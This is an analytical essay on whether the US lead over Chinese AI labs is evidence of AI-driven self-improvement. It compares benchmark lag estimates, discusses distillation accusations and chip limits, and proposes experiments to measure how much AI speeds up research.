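Shrinking steps would still not prove that AI was the cause, because a lab that doubles its chips every few months could produce the same pattern. Burtsev argues that the slope of a benchmark alone isn't enough to identify compounding, and that researchers have to estimate both the gain from AI and the growing difficulty over several development cycles. Cunningham and colleagues list what labs could publish to make these estimates possible, including how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances came from AI.

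The most direct evidence would come from a trial measuring how much a more capable model raises research productivity. For example, a lab could give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest and compare the two groups' results. Repeating this with each generation would show whether the gain per ECI point is rising toward the 15% threshold. A cheaper option in the paper is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most said that extra researchers would achieve little without extra computing power, better models alone would be unlikely to keep the loop going.

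## How far Chinese labs trail US labs

In spring 2026, estimates of how far one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed the best US models ranged from about two to eight months. People who argue that the US lead is a sign of self-improvement usually assume a lead of six to twelve months, which overlaps only the upper end of that range. The main estimates all put US models ahead but differ on the size of the lead, mostly because they measure different things.

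### Lag and capability gap

Lag is how long after a leader reaches a level of capability a follower reaches it too. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities on the same day, measured in points on a scale.

Suppose US labs release models that score 150 on January 1, 156 on May 1 and 160 on September 1. On October 1, a Chinese lab releases a model that scores 154. The capability gap that day is 6 points. The lag is harder to work out, because no US model scored exactly 154. There are three common ways to estimate it:

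| Method | What it compares the Chinese model with | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Next model above | The US model that scored 156 in May | 5 months |
| Next model below | The US model that scored 150 in January | 9 months |
| Fitted lines | A straight line through the US scores, which passes 154 in late March | 6 months |

The first method gives the shortest lag, since US labs had certainly passed 154 by May, and the second gives the longest. Fitted lines smooth out the jumps, but they assume steady progress and can hide a recent change of pace. Analysts who use them usually fit a second line to the Chinese models and measure the distance between the two.

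scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied all three methods to Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot announced in July 2026. On a preliminary Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the next model above it, GPT-5.4 Pro, and 5.3 months behind the next one below, GPT-5.3-Codex. The fitted lines gave 6.1 months. That is outside the range of the other two because real models rarely fall exactly on their trend lines.

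The lag also changes from day to day. If a Chinese lab releases a new best model every four months, and each is three months behind US models when it comes out, the lag grows from three months to seven before the next release and averages five. A lag measured on release day will therefore be lower than an average over all days, even if both are correct.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI compared the best US and Chinese models on the ECI for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag was never below four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Every model at the frontier during this period came from the United States.

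The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a similar lag in its own tests. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and math, and combined the results using a statistical model much like the one behind the ECI. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points on CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so its odds on any given task were about 12 times as high. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that the agency picked tests to favor US models.

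The British government's figures cover only cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Zhipu released in June, matched the best models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lag had shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that the result doesn't carry over to other capabilities, or show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

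A second Epoch AI study compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. These two figures aren't very consistent, because the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months.

Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decided when a model had caught up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that was probably still a little worse could qualify. When Epoch AI instead required a higher score, the lag rose to six months.

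| Source | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and best US | Nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and best closed | Cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
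| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and best US | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 by fitted lines |

### Public and private tests

Several people measured DeepSeek V4 Pro within a few months, and their estimates of how far it trails US models ranged from about two to eight months, depending on the tests. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with US models that were two months old. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* got 2.2 months by finding the next model above it on a popular index of benchmark scores. AISI's short cybersecurity tasks gave five months, and CAISI's tests gave eight.

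One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public test questions, or train on them by accident. CAISI used two tests that were not public. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46% and 79%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, only six points behind GPT-5.5.

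*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were about eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones.

Secrecy can't explain all of this, though. Both models scored above 95% on all three of CAISI's public math tests, so those tests were too easy to separate them. On a hard hacking test that CAISI built from an existing platform's challenges, V4 Pro scored only 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. The private tests may therefore show a longer lag partly because they are harder or involve longer tasks. They are still the better guide to the lead at the frontier, because the easy tests can't separate the top models.

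### Percentages and months

Some reports give the lead as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. One widely repeated figure, 2.7%, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A lead of several months can look small as a percentage difference in ECI scores. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Kimi K2.6 was about 4% behind, but the frontier had been taking nearly six months to improve by that much. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, is only 20% behind GPT-5.5 by this measure, though it is much less capable.

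The percentage also depends on where a scale starts. Epoch AI could add 1,000 to every ECI score without changing what the index measures, and the 4% gap would shrink to 0.6%. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 37% behind GPT-5.5. Percentages from different indexes can't be compared, and converting one into months requires knowing how fast scores on that index have been rising.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

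Many of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with US ones. The two comparisons have been nearly the same, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed. But Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its strongest models private, and a few US companies release theirs.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. US companies therefore lead in closed models but trail in open-weight ones. A lag for "open models" would describe Moonshot's position fairly well but understate how far behind US open-weight developers are.

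The measured lag also depends on which date is used for a model. Raschka counts from the day a model's weights become public, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. Testers had scored it a week earlier, and counting from then would make the lag about 57 days.

### Where "six to twelve months" comes from

None of the main estimates of the lag gives a range of six to twelve months. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind and most likely six. Alberto, in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, wrote that experts had commonly put the lag at six to nine months, and argued in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had reduced it to zero. That claim was too strong, because Kimi K3 did best on benchmarks that Moonshot had chosen, and even there it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35.

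The closest match is scaling01's forecast of how long Chinese labs would need to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. The lags given so far instead measure how long ago US labs reached the level that Chinese labs have now. In the forecast, the trend for all leading Chinese models implied 11 months. Zhipu's steeper trend implied 8.8 months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5.

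The forward-looking lag is arguably more relevant to a race, but it depends on guesses about how fast the follower will improve. The central estimates of this lag were probably too high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available for testing by late October, less than seven months after Mythos Preview. On the scale Raschka uses, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5, whose ECI score of 160 is close to the 161 that scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview. The two scales may not agree exactly, but a Chinese lab seems to have reached Mythos Preview's level about two months sooner than even the faster trend implied.

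A lead of six months is well within the published range. A lead of twelve has little support from any backward-looking estimate since 2024.

### The revised index of autumn 2026

By November 2026, the US lead looked much larger on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 or 19 points behind. Weeks earlier, the best open-weight model had trailed the leader by 3 points.

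Most of that change came from a new version of the index. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several tests, which Artificial Analysis replaces as models master them. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), version 5 came out on October 28 and put 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or hidden answers. It also gave much more weight to long practical tasks for agents. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

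Fable 5.2 then added about 6 or 7 points to the gap in November. (Claude Opus 5.5's score moved from 58 to 59 between the reports, so a one-point difference means little.) In total, the gap grew by 15 or 16 points, 9 of them from changing the tests and the rest from better US models.

This had happened before. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 60 and Kimi K2.6 at 54. In June, after a smaller revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed them at 55 and 43, so the gap had doubled from 6 points to 12 in under two months.

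The new version probably measures the size of the lead more accurately, since it agrees with the private tests that CAISI and others ran. On a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But Kimi had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The change of tests is not evidence that Chinese labs slowed down or US labs sped up that autumn. Qi Ruifeng's impression that Chinese labs dropped back in the second half of 2026 may be partly due to this revision.

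To follow the lead over time, one needs a scale that stays the same. Artificial Analysis introduced one alongside version 5. Its Progress Index places the main language models released since November 2022 on a single scale, using a method modeled on the ECI. Raschka's figures use this index and the next model above:

| Chinese model | When its weights became public | Lag that day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
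| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

On this measure, the best Chinese models were closing the gap with US models in 2026. The method gives the shortest possible lag, and Artificial Analysis's tests have tended to favor Chinese models more than CAISI's do, so the true lag in November was probably longer than two months. The downward trend in the lag is more reliable than the estimates of its length, though it is based on only three models.

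The capability gap looks worse for China. On December 3, Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached Kimi's level on September 1, so US labs had gained about 31 points in the ten weeks before Fable 5.2 came out.

A backward-looking lag doesn't reflect a jump like this. The calculation uses only the date on which a US model passed 337, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 93 days behind on December 3 even if Fable 5.2 had scored 468 instead of 368. Fable 5.2 will affect the lag later, through how long Chinese labs take to reach 368. If none has reached that score by May 9, 2027, the lag behind Fable 5.2 will be more than six months.

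### Released models and the lead inside labs

Every estimate compares released models, or at least models that outsiders can test. The lead inside the labs could be larger or smaller, depending on how long each side keeps a model before releasing it:

internal lead = lag between releases + time the US lab held its model − time the Chinese lab held its model

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later but gave access only to a limited group of users. Claude Fable 5, the first widely available model of about the same ability, came out on June 9, so Anthropic had that level of capability for three and a half months before the public did. If a Chinese lab released a model that matched Fable 5 three months later, after using it internally for one month, the gap between public releases would be three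 months, but the gap between internal models would be five and a half.

How long Chinese labs hold models before releasing them is unknown, and it may not be long. scaling01 thinks US labs test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the US lead. If Chinese labs also kept strong models to themselves for months, the correction for release delays would mostly cancel out.

When US labs change how long they hold models before release, their lead can also appear to change. scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models amid legal uncertainty about releasing them. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than seven weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which fits that suspicion.

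## Whether the US lead is evidence of self-improvement

People who treat the US lead as a sign of self-improvement rarely spell out the argument. It needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. US labs lead Chinese labs by some months.
2. Ordinary advantages, such as more chips and money, don't explain the lead.
3. Self-improvement at US labs would explain it.
4. Chinese labs have no self-improvement loop of their own, or a much weaker one.
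5. Therefore, US labs already have such a loop.

The published estimates support a US lead of some months. But the conclusion that this lead shows self-improvement is vague, because the companies' disclosures already establish that models do part of the work at US labs. The lead is worth examining only as evidence that the models' work has made those labs faster.

### Qi Ruifeng's version

Qi Ruifeng (祁) gives the most careful version of the argument in his December 2026 essay. He was responding to an Artificial Analysis ranking in which the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth. Qi accepts that this is partly because the tests changed, since a Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old ones. But he thinks the new tests better measure what matters, such as long coding tasks. He asks whether the US lead has grown only because of the timing of releases, or because the competition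 now works differently.

He first gives ordinary explanations for the US lead. Besides the limits on chips and distillation, he notes that Chinese labs caught up partly through efficient engineering, and that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as quality.

Qi adds self-improvement to these causes. AI companies sell their models and also use them to develop new ones, so the lab with the best coding model also has the best tool for AI research. If that tool helps the lab finish its next model sooner, a lead in capability also speeds up the lab's progress. Distillation used to counteract this, because Chinese models trained on Claude's outputs learned more when Claude was stronger. Qi suspects that US labs now let less of their progress leak out and make more use of it themselves.

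Most of this reasoning starts from self-improvement and works out its effect on the gap between US and Chinese labs. Qi takes METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic as evidence that self-improvement has begun, then considers how it would affect Chinese labs if it continued. He thinks the evidence is still too thin to show a lasting difference in speed, let alone a permanent US lead. The popular version instead infers self-improvement from the US lead, with no other evidence.

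### Ordinary explanations

The US lead predates the self-improvement that is supposed to explain it. Chinese models trailed US models by seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, and the longest lag, 14 months, came well before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025. So US labs were able to lead by more than a year without agents doing their research.

US labs that have published little about self-improvement are ahead too. In the ranking that Qi discusses, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 62, level with GPT-6.2 Astra and 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also puts Meta ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. Google and Meta may use their models as heavily as Anthropic does, but an advantage shared by all four companies is a simpler explanation for their lead than four separate self-improvement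 loops.

Chips are the most obvious advantage the US labs share. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei's are much weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running models. In CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says Chinese researchers are very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware, but that the shortage does "still bite". A lab with fewer chips can't test as many ideas or train models as large.

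The difference in money is just as large, at least for the start-ups. HotNews.ro's *Creștere de 400% a veniturilor unei companii de AI din China*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Zhipu spent 2.1 billion yuan (about $310 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $142 million. It puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion by the end of July, presumably at an annual rate. Zhipu's annualized revenue was less than a two-hundredth of that. Zhipu has made up some of the difference by raising nearly $10 billion from investors since listing its shares in January, according to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. Money is a weaker explanation for why Alibaba and ByteDance trail, because both are very large companies.

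Chinese labs also have fewer people. Qian writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what US labs do. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian adds that China's industry for post-training data, the specialized material used after pretraining, is at a much earlier stage. This matters more than it used to because post-training takes a growing share of computing power. By one estimate she cites, it used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026.

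A lab that improved at half the leader's pace would fall another six months behind each year. Chinese labs have avoided falling further behind every year despite these disadvantages, largely because following takes fewer resources than leading. They can read US papers, see which approaches worked and train on US models' answers.

### Distillation

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this last method, though the companies it names have not confirmed its attributions. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers in September.

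| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

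The totals don't show how the labs rank, because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and similar traces. It says that in some cases they recovered Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally hides, and trained on it. The FBI and two other US agencies made a similar general accusation on September 8. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Beijing calls such claims unfounded and says many AI companies use distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

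Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved a model. In February, Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it supports export controls, which rapid Chinese progress makes look ineffective. It also says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than the labs collected improved a model significantly. That makes a large effect plausible, but the research didn't measure the effect on Qwen or Kimi.

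If distillation from US models has helped Chinese labs a great deal, the US lead has been smaller than it would be if each side worked alone. The size of the lead then depends partly on how well US labs prevent Chinese labs from training on their models' answers, which is separate from how US labs do their research.

### Chinese labs' own loops

Chinese labs also use models to build models. MiniMax says M2.7 spent its 100 rounds of improvement rewriting the software around a model, so the 30% improvement didn't come from new weights. M2.7 searched for better settings (such as how randomly the model picks its next word), wrote more specific working instructions, and added a check for agents that repeat themselves.

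MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of one team's workflow, but it doesn't define "handle", so this figure can't be compared with the 26% of research and development that Claude leads at Anthropic. MiniMax also tested M2.7 on machine-learning contests, which allow a better comparison. M2.7 won medals in 66.6% of them on average, against 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for GPT-5.4. By MiniMax's own results, its research assistant was a little worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

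The most ambitious published Chinese work is academic. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, describe a system from Shanghai that repeats a cycle of reading earlier findings, designing a change, running the experiment and analyzing the result. They applied it to three parts of AI development:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Designing a cheaper attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to each other | 105 of 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet, a human design, the best of them by 0.97 points |
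| Cleaning pretraining data | Average benchmark scores rose by 3.96 points |
| Designing reinforcement learning algorithms | Scores on one set of competition math problems rose by up to 12.5 points over GRPO, a standard method |

The gain of 0.97 points is almost three times what recent human designs had added. However, each trial took only tens to hundreds of chip-hours, so the improvements might not carry over to a frontier model. The team released the system publicly, so US labs can use it too.

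Chinese companies talk about self-improvement in much the same way as US ones. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), a June report in the South China Morning Post, quotes Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model. In March she predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year, and said her field had begun to see an "actionable path" to it. Like many of the US statements, this is a forecast by someone with a model to promote.

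Zhipu was more specific in September, when it said it would put about 60% of a $5 billion fundraising round into its next GLM model, "fully self-training" and the computing power for both. According to 量子位, the company's filing defines "fully self-training" as training the next GLM in environments that the previous GLM built, with models also producing the data and improving the software that runs on the chips. People would still check samples of the data. 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are also working on automated training and that many of the results are already in use, but that no company claims to have achieved full self-training.

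Chinese labs have apparently used Claude too. Anthropic says Alibaba used it to develop reinforcement learning environments, research model architectures and build internal infrastructure. Anthropic also says Zhipu used it to write training tasks, filter data and grade its models' answers, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. If so, these labs used some of the same models as Anthropic's staff, although Anthropic found no such use of its restricted Mythos models.

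Chinese labs therefore have a self-improvement loop too, though it may well be weaker, since they have fewer chips for agents and their own models are worse. Nobody has done at a Chinese lab what METR did at Anthropic, so the difference is unknown.

### What a loop would do to the lead

A self-improvement loop changes how fast a lab improves, so the evidence for one would be a change in the US lead over time rather than the lead's initial size.

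Suppose a follower trails by seven months and both labs improve at the same pace. If we measure capability in months of progress at that pace, the capability gap is also 7. Then the leader's models start to help with research and its speed doubles, while the follower carries on as before. After t months:

capability gap = 7 + t

lag = 7 for the first seven months, then (7 + t) / 2

The lag doesn't change at first because the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up, and the follower takes as long to get from one of those levels to the next as the leader did. The last two columns show what happens if both labs double their speed.

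| Months since the speed-up | Gap if only the leader doubles | Lag if only the leader doubles | Gap if both double | Lag if both double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 19 | 9.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 31 | 15.5 | 7 | 3.5 |

When only the leader speeds up, the capability gap grows in a year from 7 to 19 months' worth of progress at the old rate. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is a rise from about 8 points to 22. Over the same year, the lag grows only from 7 to 9.5 months, and even if the leader became infinitely fast, it would reach just 12. A recent speed-up is therefore possible even if the lag looks steady, and a lag of 9.5 months wouldn't prove one, because it could equally be left over from 2024.

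If both sides start improving twice as fast and the capability gap between them stays the same, the time lag halves. An observer who watched only the lag would mistakenly think that the US was losing its advantage.

The actual record looks more like this second case. Suppose Chinese labs were four months behind in October 2025 and then kept their old pace while the US frontier moved 1.4 times as fast, roughly its rate over the past year. By November 2026 they would have been about six and a half months behind. On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model was only about two months behind. That measure gives short lags, but the lag it gives had still halved since early 2025. Chinese labs have therefore probably sped up too, whether by copying, running loops of their own or using more chips. These figures give little evidence of a speed-up confined to US labs, which the argument from the lead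 depends on.

### How much the lead should change a reader's mind

A wet street is usually good evidence of rain, because streets are nearly always wet after rain and seldom wet otherwise. If a truck washes the street every morning, wet pavement is hardly evidence at all. Statisticians express the difference as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if the claim is true / chance of the observation if it is false

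Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the observation. A ratio of 3 turns even odds (50%) into three to one (75%).

The US lead is only weak evidence that AI help has made US labs substantially faster. If AI help has had that effect, a lead of some months is very likely, say 90%. If it hasn't, a lead is still very likely, say 85%, because chips, money and staff had already produced one before agents existed. The likelihood ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06, which would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 51%.

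Those probabilities are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on them. For the ratio to reach 3, the US would need to have had at most a one-in-three chance of being a few months ahead without AI help, which is very hard to believe given the record since 2023.

The size of the US lead may count slightly against the claim that a US lab already has a fully autonomous loop. If such a loop had been running for a year and had made research many times faster, the capability gap should be enormous by now.

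### The widening of late 2026

A change in the US lead is better evidence of self-improvement than the size of the lead, and the capability gap widened in the autumn of 2026. Part of the reported change came from new tests, but Claude Fable 5.2 also moved well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a scale that stayed the same. This would have been moderate evidence that US labs had sped up if nothing else had changed that autumn, but the US had also begun to obstruct the ways Chinese labs keep up.

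Anthropic strengthened its detection of distillation when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, and in September Fable 5.1 blocked a common trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because of these defenses. The article says they have slowed Moonshot too.

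The new chip rule can't have caused the gap that people saw in November, because it took effect on November 19, ten days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defenses against distillation affect smaller updates in the near term, while limits on remote computing will hit the large pretraining runs behind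 flagship models.

The gap also depends on when companies release models. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in Artificial Analysis's ranking in July to ninth by September because US companies had released newer models.

The table applies the same method to the widening, again with guessed probabilities.

| Observation | Chance if AI has sped up US labs | Chance if it hasn't | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 50% becomes |
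|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead of some months | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A wider capability gap, with no new restrictions | 75% | 35% | 2.1 | 68% |
| A wider capability gap, with new restrictions | 80% | 65% | 1.2 | 55% |

The restrictions make a wider gap likely even if US labs haven't sped up at all, so a wider gap is much weaker evidence that they have.

This problem will get worse in 2027. According to The Business Times' source, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to overseas computing power. If each release were still three months behind when it came out, the average lag would grow from six months to nine even if nothing changed at US labs. Tom's Hardware also arrives at a lag of up to nine months, starting from a September estimate of three to six, and attributes the increase entirely to chips and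 distillation.

Comparing the lag with the capability gap can partly separate these causes. In the worked example, a leader that doubles its speed for a year produces a gap of 19 and a lag of 9.5 months. If the follower stops improving for a year while the leader keeps its old pace, the gap is also 19, but the lag is 19 months. In November 2026 the capability gap was wide and the lag was still short, so the gap came more from US labs jumping ahead than from Chinese labs stalling. The jump could still have come from a larger model or new chips. The jump is also visible in the US labs' own scores, so the comparison with China adds very little.

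## What would confirm or refute the claim

The US lead over China is weak evidence of how US labs do their research, so better evidence has to come from inside the labs. The relevant evidence depends on the version of the claim. For each version, the last column of the table lists observations we could expect whether or not it is true.

| Version | Would confirm it | Would refute it | Would leave it open |
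|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | One documented case of a model's code, data or grades going into its successor | Records showing that people did all of this work themselves | A statement that a model helped create itself, with no details |
| Acceleration | Randomly chosen teams make much slower progress without AI, using the same number of chips | Teams without AI keep up with the rest | Staff polls, AI's share of the code, one very good model, or an unchanged pace despite heavy use of AI |
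| Compounding | Over several generations, equal steps in capability take less and less time, and trials trace this to the newer models | Staff with the newest model get no more research done than staff with the one before | A single doubling of the pace |
| Autonomy | A model with a stock of chips produces a better frontier model, and the logs show no human choices along the way | The logs show people making important choices | Agents that work alone for days, or high scores on research benchmarks |

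Labs have documented many cases of assistance, so the first row is no longer in doubt. The entries for autonomy apply only to the training runs someone has examined, since a model may make the important choices next year even if people make them this year.

An unchanged pace of progress would not necessarily refute the claim that AI is speeding up a lab's research, because progress tends to get harder and the lab might have slowed down without AI.

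### Withholding AI from some teams

If AI is accelerating a lab's research, that research would go more slowly without it, so the most direct test is to take AI away from part of the lab. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI systems alone, and people working with AI. If AI systems alone do best, the lab could hand more of its work to them. If people with AI do best, people still contribute something, but the trial would have to control how people and AI work together to show whether the people supply ideas or only catch mistakes.

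Tests that use set tasks leave out much of what makes research slow, such as coordinating with other teams. A lab could instead randomly choose some of its real projects to go without AI for six weeks. It would have to give every project the same number of chips, or the result could be badly wrong.

Suppose a lab has 20 teams and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. Without AI, each team runs four. With AI, the teams could together run more than the chips allow, so giving AI to all 20 raises the total from 80 experiments to 100, a gain of 25%. But if only ten teams lose AI, those ten run 40 experiments, which leaves enough chips for the other ten to run 60. Teams with AI then run six experiments each while teams without it run four, so the gain appears to be 50%. Limiting each team to five experiments a week would give the correct figure of 25%.

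The trial could also understate AI's effect, because teams without AI would still use software and data that models had produced earlier. And labs have reasons not to run it. Developers in METR's second trial avoided tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and a company racing its competitors won't want to slow down its own projects.

Withholding only the newest model, as in the trial that would test for compounding, would disrupt the lab's work much less but couldn't measure the total effect of AI.

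### Progress compared with chips and staff

Without a trial, the next best evidence is a record of how much progress a lab gets from its chips and staff. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but the public can't tell how much of that speed-up came from extra chips for experiments.

Suppose a lab's researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given score twice in one year and three times in the next. If their experiments used 100 units of compute in the first year and 150 in the second, progress per unit stayed the same, and the extra compute could explain the whole speed-up. If the experiments used 100 units in both years, something else must have caused the speed-up, such as AI, new staff or a run of good ideas.

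Even if the ratio stayed constant, AI could be helping, since later improvements usually take more experiments to find. The lab would have to publish several years of figures to show how fast the ratio was falling before staff had agents. Efficiency is also an incomplete measure of progress. As Chan and colleagues point out, scoring 50% on a test could take fewer resources every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

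Outsiders usually lack even the basic figures. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Claude Mythos Preview, gives a guess of about 10^27 operations for the model's training, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. That would be normal for the industry. But the author found no reliable estimates for Anthropic's other recent models, so he or she couldn't rule out that the run was unusually large for the company.

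Dividing progress by the number of researchers would help test whether hiring explains a speed-up. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that figure covers the whole company. Chan and colleagues would count only researchers, team by team. They warn that this number could stay high or even rise as AI takes over more work, because people become more valuable while some tasks still depend on them. Continued hiring is therefore not evidence against automation.

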